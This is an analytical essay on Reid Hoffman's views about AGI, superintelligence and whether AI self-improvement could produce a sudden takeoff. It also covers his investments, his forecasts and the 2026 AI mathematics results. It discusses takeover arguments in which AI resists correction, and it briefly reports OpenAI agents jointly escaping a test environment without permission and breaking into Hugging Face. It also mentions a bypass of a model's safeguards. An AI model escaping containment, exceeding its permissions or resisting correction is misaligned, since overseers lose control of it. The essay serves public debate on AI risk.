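# Reid Hoffman on AGI, superintelligence and the pace of AI

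## Hoffman's role in AI and the fast-takeoff argument

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and venture capitalist, best known for co-founding the professional network LinkedIn. He was an early donor to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later sat on its board. Since 2023 he has written two books about AI. In them and in many interviews, he argues for building it quickly and fixing its faults along the way. He expects AI to change medicine, education and office work a great deal, but doubts that it will suddenly advance beyond human control. He disagrees on this point with writers from the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965 to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in 2025, who argue that AI able to improve AI could far surpass people.

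### From OpenAI donor to drug-discovery founder

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. In *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, an excerpt from his 2025 book, Hoffman says he was one of its first philanthropic supporters. In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit partnership to fund its work, and Hoffman led the first investment round and joined OpenAI's board. He told Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, that his original gift bought him no shares. A spokesperson added that Hoffman later invested in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary through his nonprofit foundation, and that any gain on those shares will go to his philanthropic work.

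Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023. According to GeekWire (2026), he cited potential conflicts with his AI investments at Greylock, the venture capital firm where he is a partner, and with his role at Inflection AI. He had founded Inflection in 2022 with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, and the startup built a conversational assistant called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff and signed a licensing deal with the startup, reportedly worth $650 million. Hoffman had ties to both sides of that deal because he had also been a Microsoft director since 2017, after the company bought LinkedIn for $26.2 billion.

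In June 2026 Hoffman told Microsoft that he would not stand for re-election to its board. He wants to get back to "founder mode" at Manas AI, according to Bloomberg's *LinkedIn Co-Founder Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft’s Board* (2026). Manas, which he launched in January 2025 with the physician Siddhartha Mukherjee, uses AI to search for cancer drugs. He remains a Microsoft director until the annual shareholder meeting, which the company's *Annual Meeting* page lists for December 8, 2026.

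He also has money in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the developer of the Claude models. In October 2025 he said Greylock had invested in the company (Fortune, 2025), and by June 2026 interviewers were introducing him as an investor in both labs.

### What he stands to gain

Hoffman gains financially when AI advances. He nearly stated this link himself in a June 2026 podcast interview, Masters of Scale's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*. Asked why OpenAI and Anthropic should each be worth close to a trillion dollars, he said the valuations make sense if AI supplies intelligence at the scale and price of electricity and these two firms are among the main suppliers. So the value of some of his holdings depends on the kind of forecast he makes in public. His OpenAI shares are a partial exception, because the proceeds go to philanthropy.

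It is less obvious which way such an interest would bias him. An investor in AI companies benefits most if customers and shareholders expect the technology to become very capable while voters and regulators expect it to stay manageable. Hoffman holds roughly these two opinions. His arguments may still be sound, but this overlap is a good reason to check them against the work of people with no such stake.

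Hoffman raises the charge himself in *The Techno-Humanist Compass*. He answers that he invests because he believes AI can do great good, and that he watches for dangers because he wants it to succeed. The 2015 gift, for which he received no shares, fits that account. But his answer only addresses his motives, and someone who invests out of honest conviction can still be slow to notice evidence against the investment.

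A dispute in June 2026 suggests how the checking might go. The US government issued an export control order that suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, after the discovery of a way around Fable's safeguards. Hoffman called the government's approach autocratic and unprincipled, though he agreed that it should step in over serious threats such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. His verdict is weak evidence about the order because he is an investor in Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’*, points out this vested interest, but also reports that cybersecurity experts widely criticized the order as disproportionate and poorly scoped, and their criticism should carry more weight than his.

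### Two books and four camps

*Impromptu: Amplifying Our Humanity Through AI* came out in March 2023. Hoffman wrote it with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, and included his exchanges with the model in the text. In the announcement, which Marginal Revolution's *First book written with GPT-4?* (2023) reproduced, he said that it was, as far as he knew, the first book written with GPT-4. The subtitle refers to human amplification, an idea that runs through his later work. On this view, AI matters mainly because it makes people more capable, so the person and the AI should be measured together.

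The second book, *Superagency* (Hoffman and Beato, 2025), appeared in January 2025. Its title refers to what happens when millions of people get a breakthrough technology at the same time, so that each person benefits from everyone else's new powers as well as their own. Hoffman likes to explain this with cars. A car lets its owner travel farther, and it also lets the doctor come to the house. He and Greg Beato, a technology writer, recommend "iterative deployment", a term they take from OpenAI, which means releasing a product, watching what people do with it, and correcting course. Kirkus Reviews was unimpressed and called the book's main ideas industry-friendly.

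*Superagency* also sorts opinion on AI into four groups, a scheme for which Hoffman has become known. Knowledge at Wharton, the magazine of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, summarized the groups after he spoke there. Doomers think AI threatens human existence and want to stop it. Gloomers think it is coming regardless and will bring job losses and displacement. Zoomers want to go as fast as possible. Bloomers, among whom Hoffman places himself, want to press ahead with some caution. According to the book, gloomers also complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from nearer harms such as disinformation and biased systems.

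The labels are useful, but they combine three separate questions: how much good AI will do, how likely a catastrophe is, and what anyone should do about it. A person might expect enormous benefits and also see a real chance of extinction. Hoffman acknowledges that some AI developers themselves believe a future superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Those developers are building AI as zoomers or bloomers would, while holding the belief that defines a doomer. Labeling someone therefore does little to show whether their argument is right.

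Hoffman's camp also takes the risks of AI seriously. At an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), he said the transition is the risk that worries him most, and recalled that nearly a century of religious war followed the arrival of the printing press in Europe. But a transition of that kind unfolds over decades, which gives people time to argue about it, whereas in the doomers' most worrying scenario people have no such time.

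### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. Definitions vary considerably, and Hoffman compares the term to a Rorschach test. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, which is close to the definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI helps build better AI, which then does the same, so that progress may compound. A fast takeoff is a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within months or less, too quickly for institutions to respond. Bostrom defined a fast takeoff more narrowly, as one lasting minutes, hours or days, and called one that takes months or years "moderate".

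### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting a dangerous fast takeoff comes in many versions. Most of them share these steps:

1. AI becomes able to do AI research.
2. Each better system speeds up work on the next one.
3. The returns to this work do not shrink fast enough to stop the process.
4. Capability therefore jumps before institutions can react.
5. The resulting system may have aims that its makers did not intend and cannot correct.

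Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the core of the argument in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He imagined a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The fifth premise appears in his proviso that all would be well if the machine was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. He also thought that someone would probably build it before the year 2000. That forecast was wrong, but this is little evidence against the premises because none of them includes a date.

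Premise 1 requires less than Good's machine, since an AI that was excellent at AI research and poor at everything else would satisfy it. But the speedup depends on how much of the research AI can do. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people still did the remaining tenth at their old pace, research would go only ten times faster. Progress would run away only if AI took over nearly all the slow steps, including the experiments that use up scarce computing time.

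Bostrom sharpened the argument most in premises 2 and 3. He proposed that a system's rate of improvement equals the "optimization power" applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance". Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into the work, and recalcitrance is how hard the next improvement is to get. Once the AI does most of the work, optimization power rises with the AI's capability. Whether improvement accelerates then depends on how recalcitrance changes.

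A little algebra makes the dependence clear. Let I stand for capability, and suppose that optimization power grows in proportion to I while recalcitrance grows in proportion to I raised to some power p. The rate of improvement is then a constant times I^(1 − p), and the possibilities are these:

| Value of p | How hard the next step gets | What capability does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Easier with each advance | Growth so steep that the formula reaches infinity in a finite time; physical limits would cut it off first |
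| 0 | No harder | Exponential growth, with every doubling taking equally long |
| Between 0 and 1 | Somewhat harder | Growth speeds up, but each doubling takes longer than the last |
| 1 | Harder in step with capability | Steady growth in a straight line |
| Above 1 | Harder faster than capability rises | Growth slows down |

Good's reasoning shows why optimization power might rise, but only evidence from actual research can show what p is. Even a favorable p does not guarantee premise 4, because the speed of growth also depends on the constant. If p is 0 and capability doubles every month, it grows about four-thousandfold in a year. If it doubles every two years, it grows by about 41% in a year. Advances speed up further research in both cases, but a legislature would be unable to respond in time only in the first.

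The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* gives reasons why the step from expert-level AI to AI beyond the top human geniuses might be short or long. It might be short because it is smaller than the steps before it. In chess and Go, programs took only a few years to go from first beating professionals to beating everyone. Recursive self-improvement would shorten the step further. It might take longer because of shortages of computing power, possible limits to the current approach, and the fact that human-made training data help a system more in reaching human level than in going past it. The comparison with chess and Go is suggestive, but research lacks the fixed rules and immediate, clear results of a game.

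By late 2026 the first two premises had moved from philosophy into the news. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), in the trade publication Defense One, reported experts' views that superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027, with AI speeding up research and potentially creating a runaway loop. The speed-up is evidence for premise 2, but it does not by itself settle whether a runaway loop will follow, which is the question in premise 3.

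The fifth premise rests on a separate argument by Bostrom that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost any aim. He added that most aims give a system reasons to protect itself, gather resources and keep its goals from being changed. An AI with the wrong goal would thus tend to resist correction. Yudkowsky and Soares built on this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers do not write a modern AI's aims directly. They train a large network until it behaves well on the training tasks, and whatever drives that behavior may produce results they did not want in new circumstances. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which shaped humans to seek nutritious food, yet humans went on to invent calorie-free sweeteners. They add that alignment, the work of getting a system to act as its developers and users intend, has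 to succeed on the first AI strong enough to take over, though developers can practice only on weaker AI. They conclude that the world should halt the race to superintelligence, a policy Hoffman opposes.

The conclusion requires all five premises, so moderate doubts about each one add up. A reader who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give all five together about a 33% chance. At 60% each, the figure is about 8%. A skeptic can therefore think the scenario unlikely without a decisive objection to any single premise. But even 8% would be a very large risk if the outcome were human extinction.

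Some of the premises can also be true while others are false, which matters for judging Hoffman. If the first four are true and the fifth is false, the world changes extremely fast under machines that do what their makers want, which might go well or might give a few people enormous power. If the fifth is true and the fourth is false, systems with the wrong goals spread gradually. Institutions then have time to act, but they still have to notice the problem and know how to fix it. A successful argument against a sudden leap would therefore rule out one route to catastrophe but not the slower one.

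The moderator at the Council on Foreign Relations asked Hoffman to argue the doomer side as if he were on a debate team. He argued that machines run at a much faster clock speed than brains and so become much smarter than people. Then either hostile humans direct the machines, or the machines pursue their own ends and humanity is in the way. This comes close to premise 5, with human misuse added. But it contains nothing like premises 1 to 3, in which AI research speeds itself up, making the leap sudden.

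## What he means by AGI and how fast he expects AI to advance

In January 2026, the media company Every released an interview titled *Reid Hoffman Makes Five Predictions About AI In 2026* (2026). Dan Shipper, who runs Every, asked Hoffman whether AI would reach AGI that year and, if not, when. Hoffman replied with what he calls his usual joke, that AGI is "the AI we haven't invented yet". He said that if AGI means AI that is substantially better than the average person at a variety of tasks, it already exists. He gave writing as an example, but called the results mixed when compared with those of good writers. He thinks "forms of superintelligence" exist too, because no person can match AI's speed and breadth of knowledge. He then asked which definition would suit 2026 and, instead of naming a date for AGI, described the work he expected AI to do that year.

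The joke makes a serious point: people tend to stop treating a task as a sign of real intelligence once a machine can do it, and a word reserved for the next achievement never applies to anything. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) complains about skeptics who keep changing the standard in this way. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems, and he thinks that time has come.

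Hoffman grants that AI has passed several of the old bars, so he is not quite one of these skeptics, but his view has a similar consequence. If AGI is partly here already and the rest is always one invention away, no event would count as its arrival, and nobody can treat its arrival as the time to reconsider.

OpenAI's charter sets a stricter test for AGI than Hoffman does, requiring "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Hoffman compares AI with an average person and doesn't require autonomy, and his "variety of tasks" might cover only a small share of what people are paid to do. An AI could write better than most people and still fail as an employee, since a job also involves finding out what the client needs and noticing when the work has gone wrong. The charter doesn't specify which humans the system must outperform, or whether "most" refers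 to tasks, jobs or wages. According to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 put less weight on AGI than the 2018 charter did.

Hoffman is right that the word is vague, but the underlying question can still be made precise. One can ask when AI will do a particular job, such as an accountant's, from the first instruction to the finished work, with nobody stepping in and at a quality the employer would accept. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) chose a similarly testable definition. He defined AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people do on a computer. One can dispute this definition because it excludes physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs, but it was specific enough for him to judge Anthropic's newest model "almost" there.

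Hoffman declines to say when AI will replace people, but he answers questions about how close it is when they are specific enough. He told Shipper, for example, that 2026 would not bring a "press-a-button" software engineer, meaning an AI that takes an assignment and completes it as a capable person would.

### Two uses of "superintelligence"

Hoffman also uses "superintelligence" more loosely than Bostrom does. When the Associated Press asked him whether humans were creating something smarter than themselves, he replied, "You already have some version of superintelligence right now" (Liedtke, 2025, *Reid Hoffman says AI could ultimately benefit the human experience*). A few months later, he called GPT-4 superintelligent in the breadth of tasks it can handle and combine, and described the speed at which AI writes a research report as superhuman, despite the report's errors (Masters of Scale,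 2025, *Trump vs Musk, superintelligence, and the next wave of AI*). But in the same answer he used the word in its stronger sense. Mark Zuckerberg had just made superintelligence a goal for Meta, and Hoffman said there was a lot of work "between here and there".

Either use is defensible, but mixing them leads to bad inferences. In the weak sense, a pocket calculator is superintelligent at arithmetic, and people have lived happily with calculators. We can infer little from that about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, the kind that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Hoffman came close to mixing the two senses in the 2025 interview, when he went straight from existing superhuman abilities to explaining why superintelligence does not make him anxious. But he also gave a separate reason, that he expects the effects to be good on balance, and he added that mistakes, misuse or carelessness could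 still make them bad.

### Savants and the chess objection

Hoffman gave his fullest account of what AI lacks in June 2023, in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* He told host Spencer Greenberg that GPT-4 was "an amazing savant", brilliant in a number of areas but no better at programming than a strong programmer. He said it was really bad at planning and that this might be hard to fix, because planning takes a lot of awareness of context and an ability to "change and reset the game" as circumstances shift.

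He used X-rays to explain why he measures the person and the AI together. He said a trained AI makes fewer errors reading them than the average radiologist, though the best radiologists still do better. He considers this the wrong comparison, because a patient would want both the AI and the radiologist to read the X-ray.

Greenberg objected that human amplification might be a brief stage in every field, as it was in chess. For most of history the best chess player was a human, then for a few years it was a human working with a machine, and now a human partner can only make the machine play worse.

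Hoffman said he did not know, but he expected amplification to last much longer outside chess and Go, which are hard for people but structurally easier for computers. He thought it might last "maybe even forever" in a broad range of activities, though he added that this was not an article of faith. He conceded that computers might take over writing detailed code, while a person with AI stayed better for a very long time at designing whole systems and working out what problem to solve.

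Hoffman measures how well a person and an AI do a task together, which can keep improving simply because the AI does. Whether the person still matters depends on how much better the pair does than the AI alone, and on whether that difference is worth a salary. In chess, the pair came to do no better than the AI alone, or worse. The same could happen in radiology if doctors often overruled correct readings. In his reply, Hoffman gives a decent reason to expect people to keep improving the result for longer in messy work, but no way to tell in advance which work will turn out to be like chess.

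Greenberg also asked what would happen if AI did reach human level at everything. Hoffman said a great deal would depend on price, and that society would change much less if such an AI cost $200 an hour to run. Greenberg thought the price would soon drop to $100, then $50, then $25. Hoffman replied that the figure was only an illustration, and that people disagree about whether computing costs will keep falling as they used to. Reaching $25 requires three halvings, which would take three years if the price halved annually and nine if it halved every three years. A high price could delay the effects of AGI for some years, but for decades only if costs nearly stopped falling.

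### His forecasts and how they have done

Hoffman told Shipper that he tries to avoid predictions. He has made quite a few all the same:

| When | Forecast | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The nine-to-five job will be extinct by 2034 | Open, and loosely worded |
| 2022 | Every profession will have an AI assistant within two to five years | Largely right for computer work; the window closes in 2027 |
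| Mid-2025 | AI will become far more reliable over the next 2 to 10 years | Open |
| January 2026 | AI agents will spread from coding to other work in 2026 | Right in direction |
| January 2026 | Directing groups of agents will take off in late 2026 or in 2027 | Open |
| January 2026 | No "press-a-button" software engineer in 2026 | Probably right |
| January 2026 | Biology might see a "move 37" in 2026 | Too hedged to check |
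| December 2026 | 2027 will be a "cyber hurricane" | Open |

His most repeated forecast is about AI assistants. In 2022, he and Saam Motamedi, another partner at Greylock, wrote that every profession would have an AI "co-pilot" within five years. In a talk the following year, which Greylock published as *AI’s Transformative Power*, he narrowed this to two to five years and said the co-pilot would be "between useful and essential". By May 2023 he was applying the same range to any professional task that involves information, according to *A.I. will change ‘any professional informational task’ in 2-5 years* (Mollman, 2023). General-purpose assistants can now help with nearly all such tasks, so he was broadly right, and he said this when many people had only just heard of ChatGPT. But the forecast was fairly easy to meet, because an assistant only has to be useful to count, and the forecast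 doesn't specify how much of the job it would do.

His predictions about economic effects were less reliable. In December 2022 he said AI could completely transform industries in as little as two years (Koterbski, 2022, *LinkedIn founder and VC Reid Hoffman says ‘human amplification’ via A.I. will*). Three years later he thought little of this had happened. He told Shipper that talk of AI's effects on areas such as hiring and electricity prices had been 98 or 99 percent fictional, and would be about 90 percent fictional in 2026. One reason may be slow adoption, which he had mentioned in the 2023 talk when he said most people still did not know how to get the most out of a search engine.

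His main prediction for 2026 was that agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks while the user does something else, would move beyond programming and reach 10 to 100 times as many people. They have certainly moved beyond programming, but the increase in users is hard to check because he gave no starting number.

"Move 37" is a move that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a 2016 Go match and that experts at first took for a mistake. Hoffman said an equivalent in biology, the field of his company Manas, wouldn't surprise him. He then reduced this to finding a research lead with perhaps a 27 percent chance of becoming a Move 37, a claim that would be hard to disprove.

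In the same interview, Hoffman said anyone smart should give some probability to AI producing new scientific ideas by itself, but that "it's not clear we're yet seeing any of that". He argued that when the mathematician Terence Tao got good results with AI, Tao was supplying much of the thinking about how to think.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

The test came within a year, when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by AI on October 6, 2026. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate the solutions to many optimization problems even slightly better than the standard methods do. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years. She wrote that the AI had invented a completely new and bizarre construction, which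 she called "alien craziness". Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three researchers who rushed to publish their own milestone before the rumored proof appeared.

In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recounts a dinner on November 19 where someone asked him whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture bearing on how the prime numbers are distributed, was still several years off. He advised against being sure of such things. The next morning he learned that Anthropic's models had proved a generalized version of it, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Aaronson notes in *I’ve been drinking wine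 in my kitchen* (2026) that researchers had long seen it as a warm-up for P versus NP.

The proofs show that Hoffman's doubt about new ideas was wrong, since a strange new construction that settles a central conjecture is a new idea by any ordinary standard. They also weaken his reply about chess, because number theory is hardly a narrow game. But as in chess, a machine can check the result, so an AI can try a great many approaches and discard the failures without asking anyone. This suggests that Hoffman was wrong to focus on how narrow a field is, and that how easily someone can tell success from failure matters more.

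The savant description holds up better. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it, and she found its citations often irrelevant. This odd mixture of abilities is much the sort Hoffman had in mind. She also imagined a future that would be heavenly for mathematicians with vision, whose ideas AI could help check and implement. That is close to human amplification, but in the Unique Games proof the AI came up with the creative construction and people were left trying to understand it afterwards.

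### Professional work in the same months

Results on ordinary professional work support him more. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the output by the standards it applies to people. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they ran the test because standard benchmarks mostly compare new AI with older AI, favor tasks that are easy to grade, and sometimes resemble what developers trained the model on. In their October results, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

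A second round in November covered six models, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. This casts doubt on Hoffman's habit of having agents check each other's code and looking at it himself only when something breaks or an agent raises a flag. If models also misjudge the quality of code, some errors would get past every agent.

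These weaknesses fit what he said in 2023 about awareness of context. His other example, planning, looks more dated, since a system that was really bad at planning probably could not produce proofs this long and deep. Even the standard benchmarks show some unevenness. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

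But AI's weak spots are shrinking quickly. When an Epoch researcher tried to hand over his job to AI in February, it failed every task. In November Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%, up from 65% for the leaders a month earlier, although GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, one developer closed about half of the remaining gap with a single new version. The last part may be the hardest, and 82% is of little use to an employer who needs reliable work. Still, the savant view describes AI at one moment, and Hoffman has given no reason to expect the weak spots to last.

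### The date he will not give

Other forecasters have fixed a definition and named a year. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Assuming it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting contests, answered 2047.

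The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel sets a higher bar than the panel, yet his date is 17 to 20 years earlier, so differing definitions cannot explain the gap. Timing might explain some of it, because the panel answered before the autumn's proofs and Patel cites progress in mathematics as a major reason he changed his mind.

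Hoffman could reasonably decline to name a single year, which would add little when informed people are two decades apart on a fairly clearly defined question. But he could still give a probability or a range, as he did for assistants (two to five years) and reliability (two to 10 years).

His recent statements suggest that he may now expect faster progress, but they don't establish this. In mid-2025 he expected AI to transform jobs over "a decade or three", with many years of people and AI working together. In *AI for All Americans*, a September 2026 essay mainly about risk and sharing the benefits, Hoffman (2026) called the decisions of the next 36 months crucial. That period, which ends in September 2029, is a deadline for policy choices, not a date for AGI. On December 7, when an interviewer asked him about 2029, he answered, "it'll be chaotic" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Reid Hoffman predicts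 a ‘cyber hurricane’ next year*).

All of this is equally consistent with Hoffman keeping his earlier view, since people can make crucial decisions decades before the full effects arrive, and with his cutting his estimate by many years. Patel had said earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, so anyone can see how much the mathematics changed his view. Because Hoffman gave no such figure, nobody can tell whether it changed his.

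## Why he doubts a sudden leap to superintelligence

Hoffman is reluctant to give dates, and more broadly he distrusts detailed stories about the future. He wrote his Oxford thesis on thought experiments. When Greenberg asked him on Clearer Thinking in 2023 to imagine a world with human-level AI, he replied that such exercises contain many hidden assumptions, so he hesitates to infer anything from them.

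Hoffman gave the example of traveling at the speed of light, which physics allows only for things without mass. Many people say they can imagine it, and *Star Trek* shows it with streaks of light going past the ship, but he said that people who picture the scene are really "imagining a broken speedometer". He also mentioned the story of an angry volcano god, which can be compelling without being true. He thought the story of AI surpassing humans was as easy to tell as the plot of *The Terminator*, and that it was irrational to single out one such story to steer against.

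The speed-of-light story fails because it breaks a known law of physics. No known law prevents AI from improving AI, so the example only shows that people can imagine impossible things. The volcano god is a closer comparison because the problem with that story is a lack of evidence. But volcanoes do erupt, and villagers who stayed away because they feared the god were safer than those who dismissed the story.

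### Detailed scenarios, gloomy and hopeful

Hoffman's objection works best against scenarios with many steps. *AI 2027*, a well-known example published in April 2025, builds its scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next. It forecasts a superhuman programmer, a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence within months of each other in 2027. A scenario with ten steps, each with a 90% chance of following from the last, has only about a 35% chance of coming true. *AI 2027* acknowledges that it may be wrong and invites rival scenarios. It makes concrete predictions because claims about the future are often too vague to be useful.

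But the five-premise argument depends on much less than this. AI research could speed itself up in many ways, so a reader who rejects every detail of *AI 2027* can still expect that to happen. Hoffman's 2023 remarks also predate *AI 2027* and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares by about two years, so they are not a reply to either.

Hoffman complained in 2023 that people were being "overly deterministic". That description only partly fits the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. MIRI wrote in *The Problem* (2024) that it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), also from MIRI, praises the scenario and still recommends some planning for futures in which AI advances slowly. Hoffman's complaint is fairer when applied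 to MIRI's view of the outcome, because the institute is much firmer in expecting an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade.

It also applies to the many hopeful stories Hoffman tells. In Marketplace's *Superagency explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), he said people should spend more time imagining what could go "magically right". People can do that without a forecast if they only want to choose goals. But in mid-2025 he also told Masters of Scale that a good outcome was the most likely one. In *No, AI isn't coming to destroy us*, Hoffman (2025) called attempts to know what is coming and when "inevitably speculative", although the title is a firm prediction.

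He often supports his optimism with history. People feared the printing press and electricity too, and in December 2026 he told Lichtenberg that every new technology seems "kind of alien" at first. This assumes that AI is similar to those inventions. A printing press could not design a better printing press, but the fast-takeoff argument is about a technology that might be able to improve itself. If Hoffman applied his caution evenly, he would be unsure how AI will turn out rather than expect it to go well.

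### His replies to the five premises

Hoffman has never answered the argument step by step, but most of his remarks bear on one premise or another:

| Premise | Hoffman's reply |
|---|---|
| 1. AI becomes able to do AI research | Current techniques may level off, or AI may stay a savant |
| 2. Each better system speeds up work on the next | No objection; he treats self-improvement as a danger to watch |
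| 3. Returns do not shrink fast enough to stop the process | No direct reply |
| 4. Capability jumps before institutions can react | Human-level AI may be expensive, and people will steer better as they get closer |
| 5. The system may have aims its makers did not intend | AI may see itself as part of human society, and larger models seem easier to align |

The argument for a sudden leap would have failed at its first step if current techniques had leveled off in 2023. Hoffman raised this possibility but did not expect it soon. In Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (2023), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that the chance of less than five years of really interesting progress "rounds to zero". Progress has not stalled in the three and a half years since, so a possible plateau is now a weaker objection to the argument. One could still come, but by late 2026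 AI was already doing part of the labs' research.

The savant reply is incomplete, because an AI that was a savant at AI research would be enough to satisfy the first premise. Programming is a large part of that research and one of the things AI does best. Hoffman himself told Every in January 2026 that better coding AI also amplifies "AI progress and development".

His example of a human-level AI that costs $200 an hour, which he offered only as an illustration, has a similar problem. AI labs would be eager to buy it even if the price never fell. Running one around the clock would cost about $1.75 million a year, and running a thousand would cost about $1.75 billion. A company worth close to a trillion dollars could pay that if the AIs sped up research enough. OpenAI's median researcher already used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in autumn 2026, or $300 an hour over an eight-hour day.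 So a high price might keep human-level AI out of ordinary offices while research accelerated inside the labs, which would give the public less warning.

Hoffman suggested that an AGI that grows up among people might see itself as "part of the human pack", though he added that humans do disastrous things too. He also wondered whether AI might care mainly about sunlight and silicon, and so have little reason to compete with creatures that need food and oxygen. But crops also need sunlight, so an AI that wanted a lot of it could still be a problem.

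Hoffman had some evidence for a related claim, that larger models are easier to align. He rated it as a little better than a hypothesis and a little worse than a proof. Greenberg pointed out that alignment failures also do more damage in more capable models, so the danger could grow even as failures became rarer. Hoffman called this a great point and said his main worry was bad people using AI. He did not say whether he expected safety to improve faster than the damage grew.

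An incident in 2026 counts against relying on AI's human upbringing. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents worked together, without permission, to escape a test environment and break into the website Hugging Face. Their training on vast amounts of human writing did not prevent this, which matters even if the agents were not hostile to people.

### Would a mix of models slow things down?

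In late 2025 Hoffman said that many of his peers belong to the "LLM religion", the belief that large language models (LLMs) alone will do everything, including superintelligence. LLMs are the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and learn mainly by predicting text. He made the remark in the Center for Humane Technology's *Possible with Reid Hoffman and Aria Finger*, and thought his peers would find it controversial. Hoffman expects the real gains to come from combining several kinds of model, possibly with an LLM directing the others.

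He may well be right, but this affects when a takeoff could start more than how fast it would go. If AI research needs a kind of model that nobody has invented, the takeoff has to wait for that invention, which LLMs might help with. None of the five premises depends on there being only one model.

Once all the parts exist, a mix of models could be slower than a single model if one part lagged behind. Suppose a system spends equal time on four kinds of model, and three of them become ten times faster. The whole system becomes only about three times faster, because the fourth takes as long as before. A mix could also be faster than a single model, if specialized models did some jobs much better than a general one could. Hoffman had given Cowen the example of AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

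Hoffman's remarks about computing power suggest a better argument. He told Cowen that it was the main constraint on AI progress, ahead of talent and data, and in late 2025 he called it the new oil. An AI lab could run a million artificial researchers and still have them all waiting to use the same chips for their experiments. The returns to extra research effort would then shrink quickly, which is what a skeptic needs to show against the third premise. But Hoffman was describing what limits progress and drew no conclusion about a takeoff. AI might also loosen the constraint by supplying some of the know-how to organize the chips, which he counted as part of it, or by finding methods that need fewer chips.

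### From "maybe never" to "which shapes"

Hoffman makes one large exception to his relaxed view, for AI that improves itself. In May 2023 he told Cowen that self-improving code and autonomy were lines to cross carefully. He was especially worried about a bot "self-evolving without any eyes on it". If someone had let one loose, he said, "We should go capture it or kill it today." In June he told Greenberg that AI groups should go into radical self-improvement very carefully, "if at all, maybe never". Yet he left self-improvement out when he argued the doomer side at the Council on Foreign Relations.

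By January 2026 his emphasis had changed. When Shipper asked him which of the "holy commandments" of AI people would have to break, Hoffman suggested, among others, the rule against self-improvement. He said developers were already doing forms of it in data, modeling and coding, and would continue to. For him, the important question was now which "shapes" of it were acceptable.

The two positions can be reconciled, because in June 2023 he was talking about *radical* self-improvement, and a programmer using AI to write training code is a much milder kind. But he didn't say how to tell where the mild kind ends. His 2023 remark about eyes comes closest to a test, and it would allow self-improvement as long as people can see what is changing.

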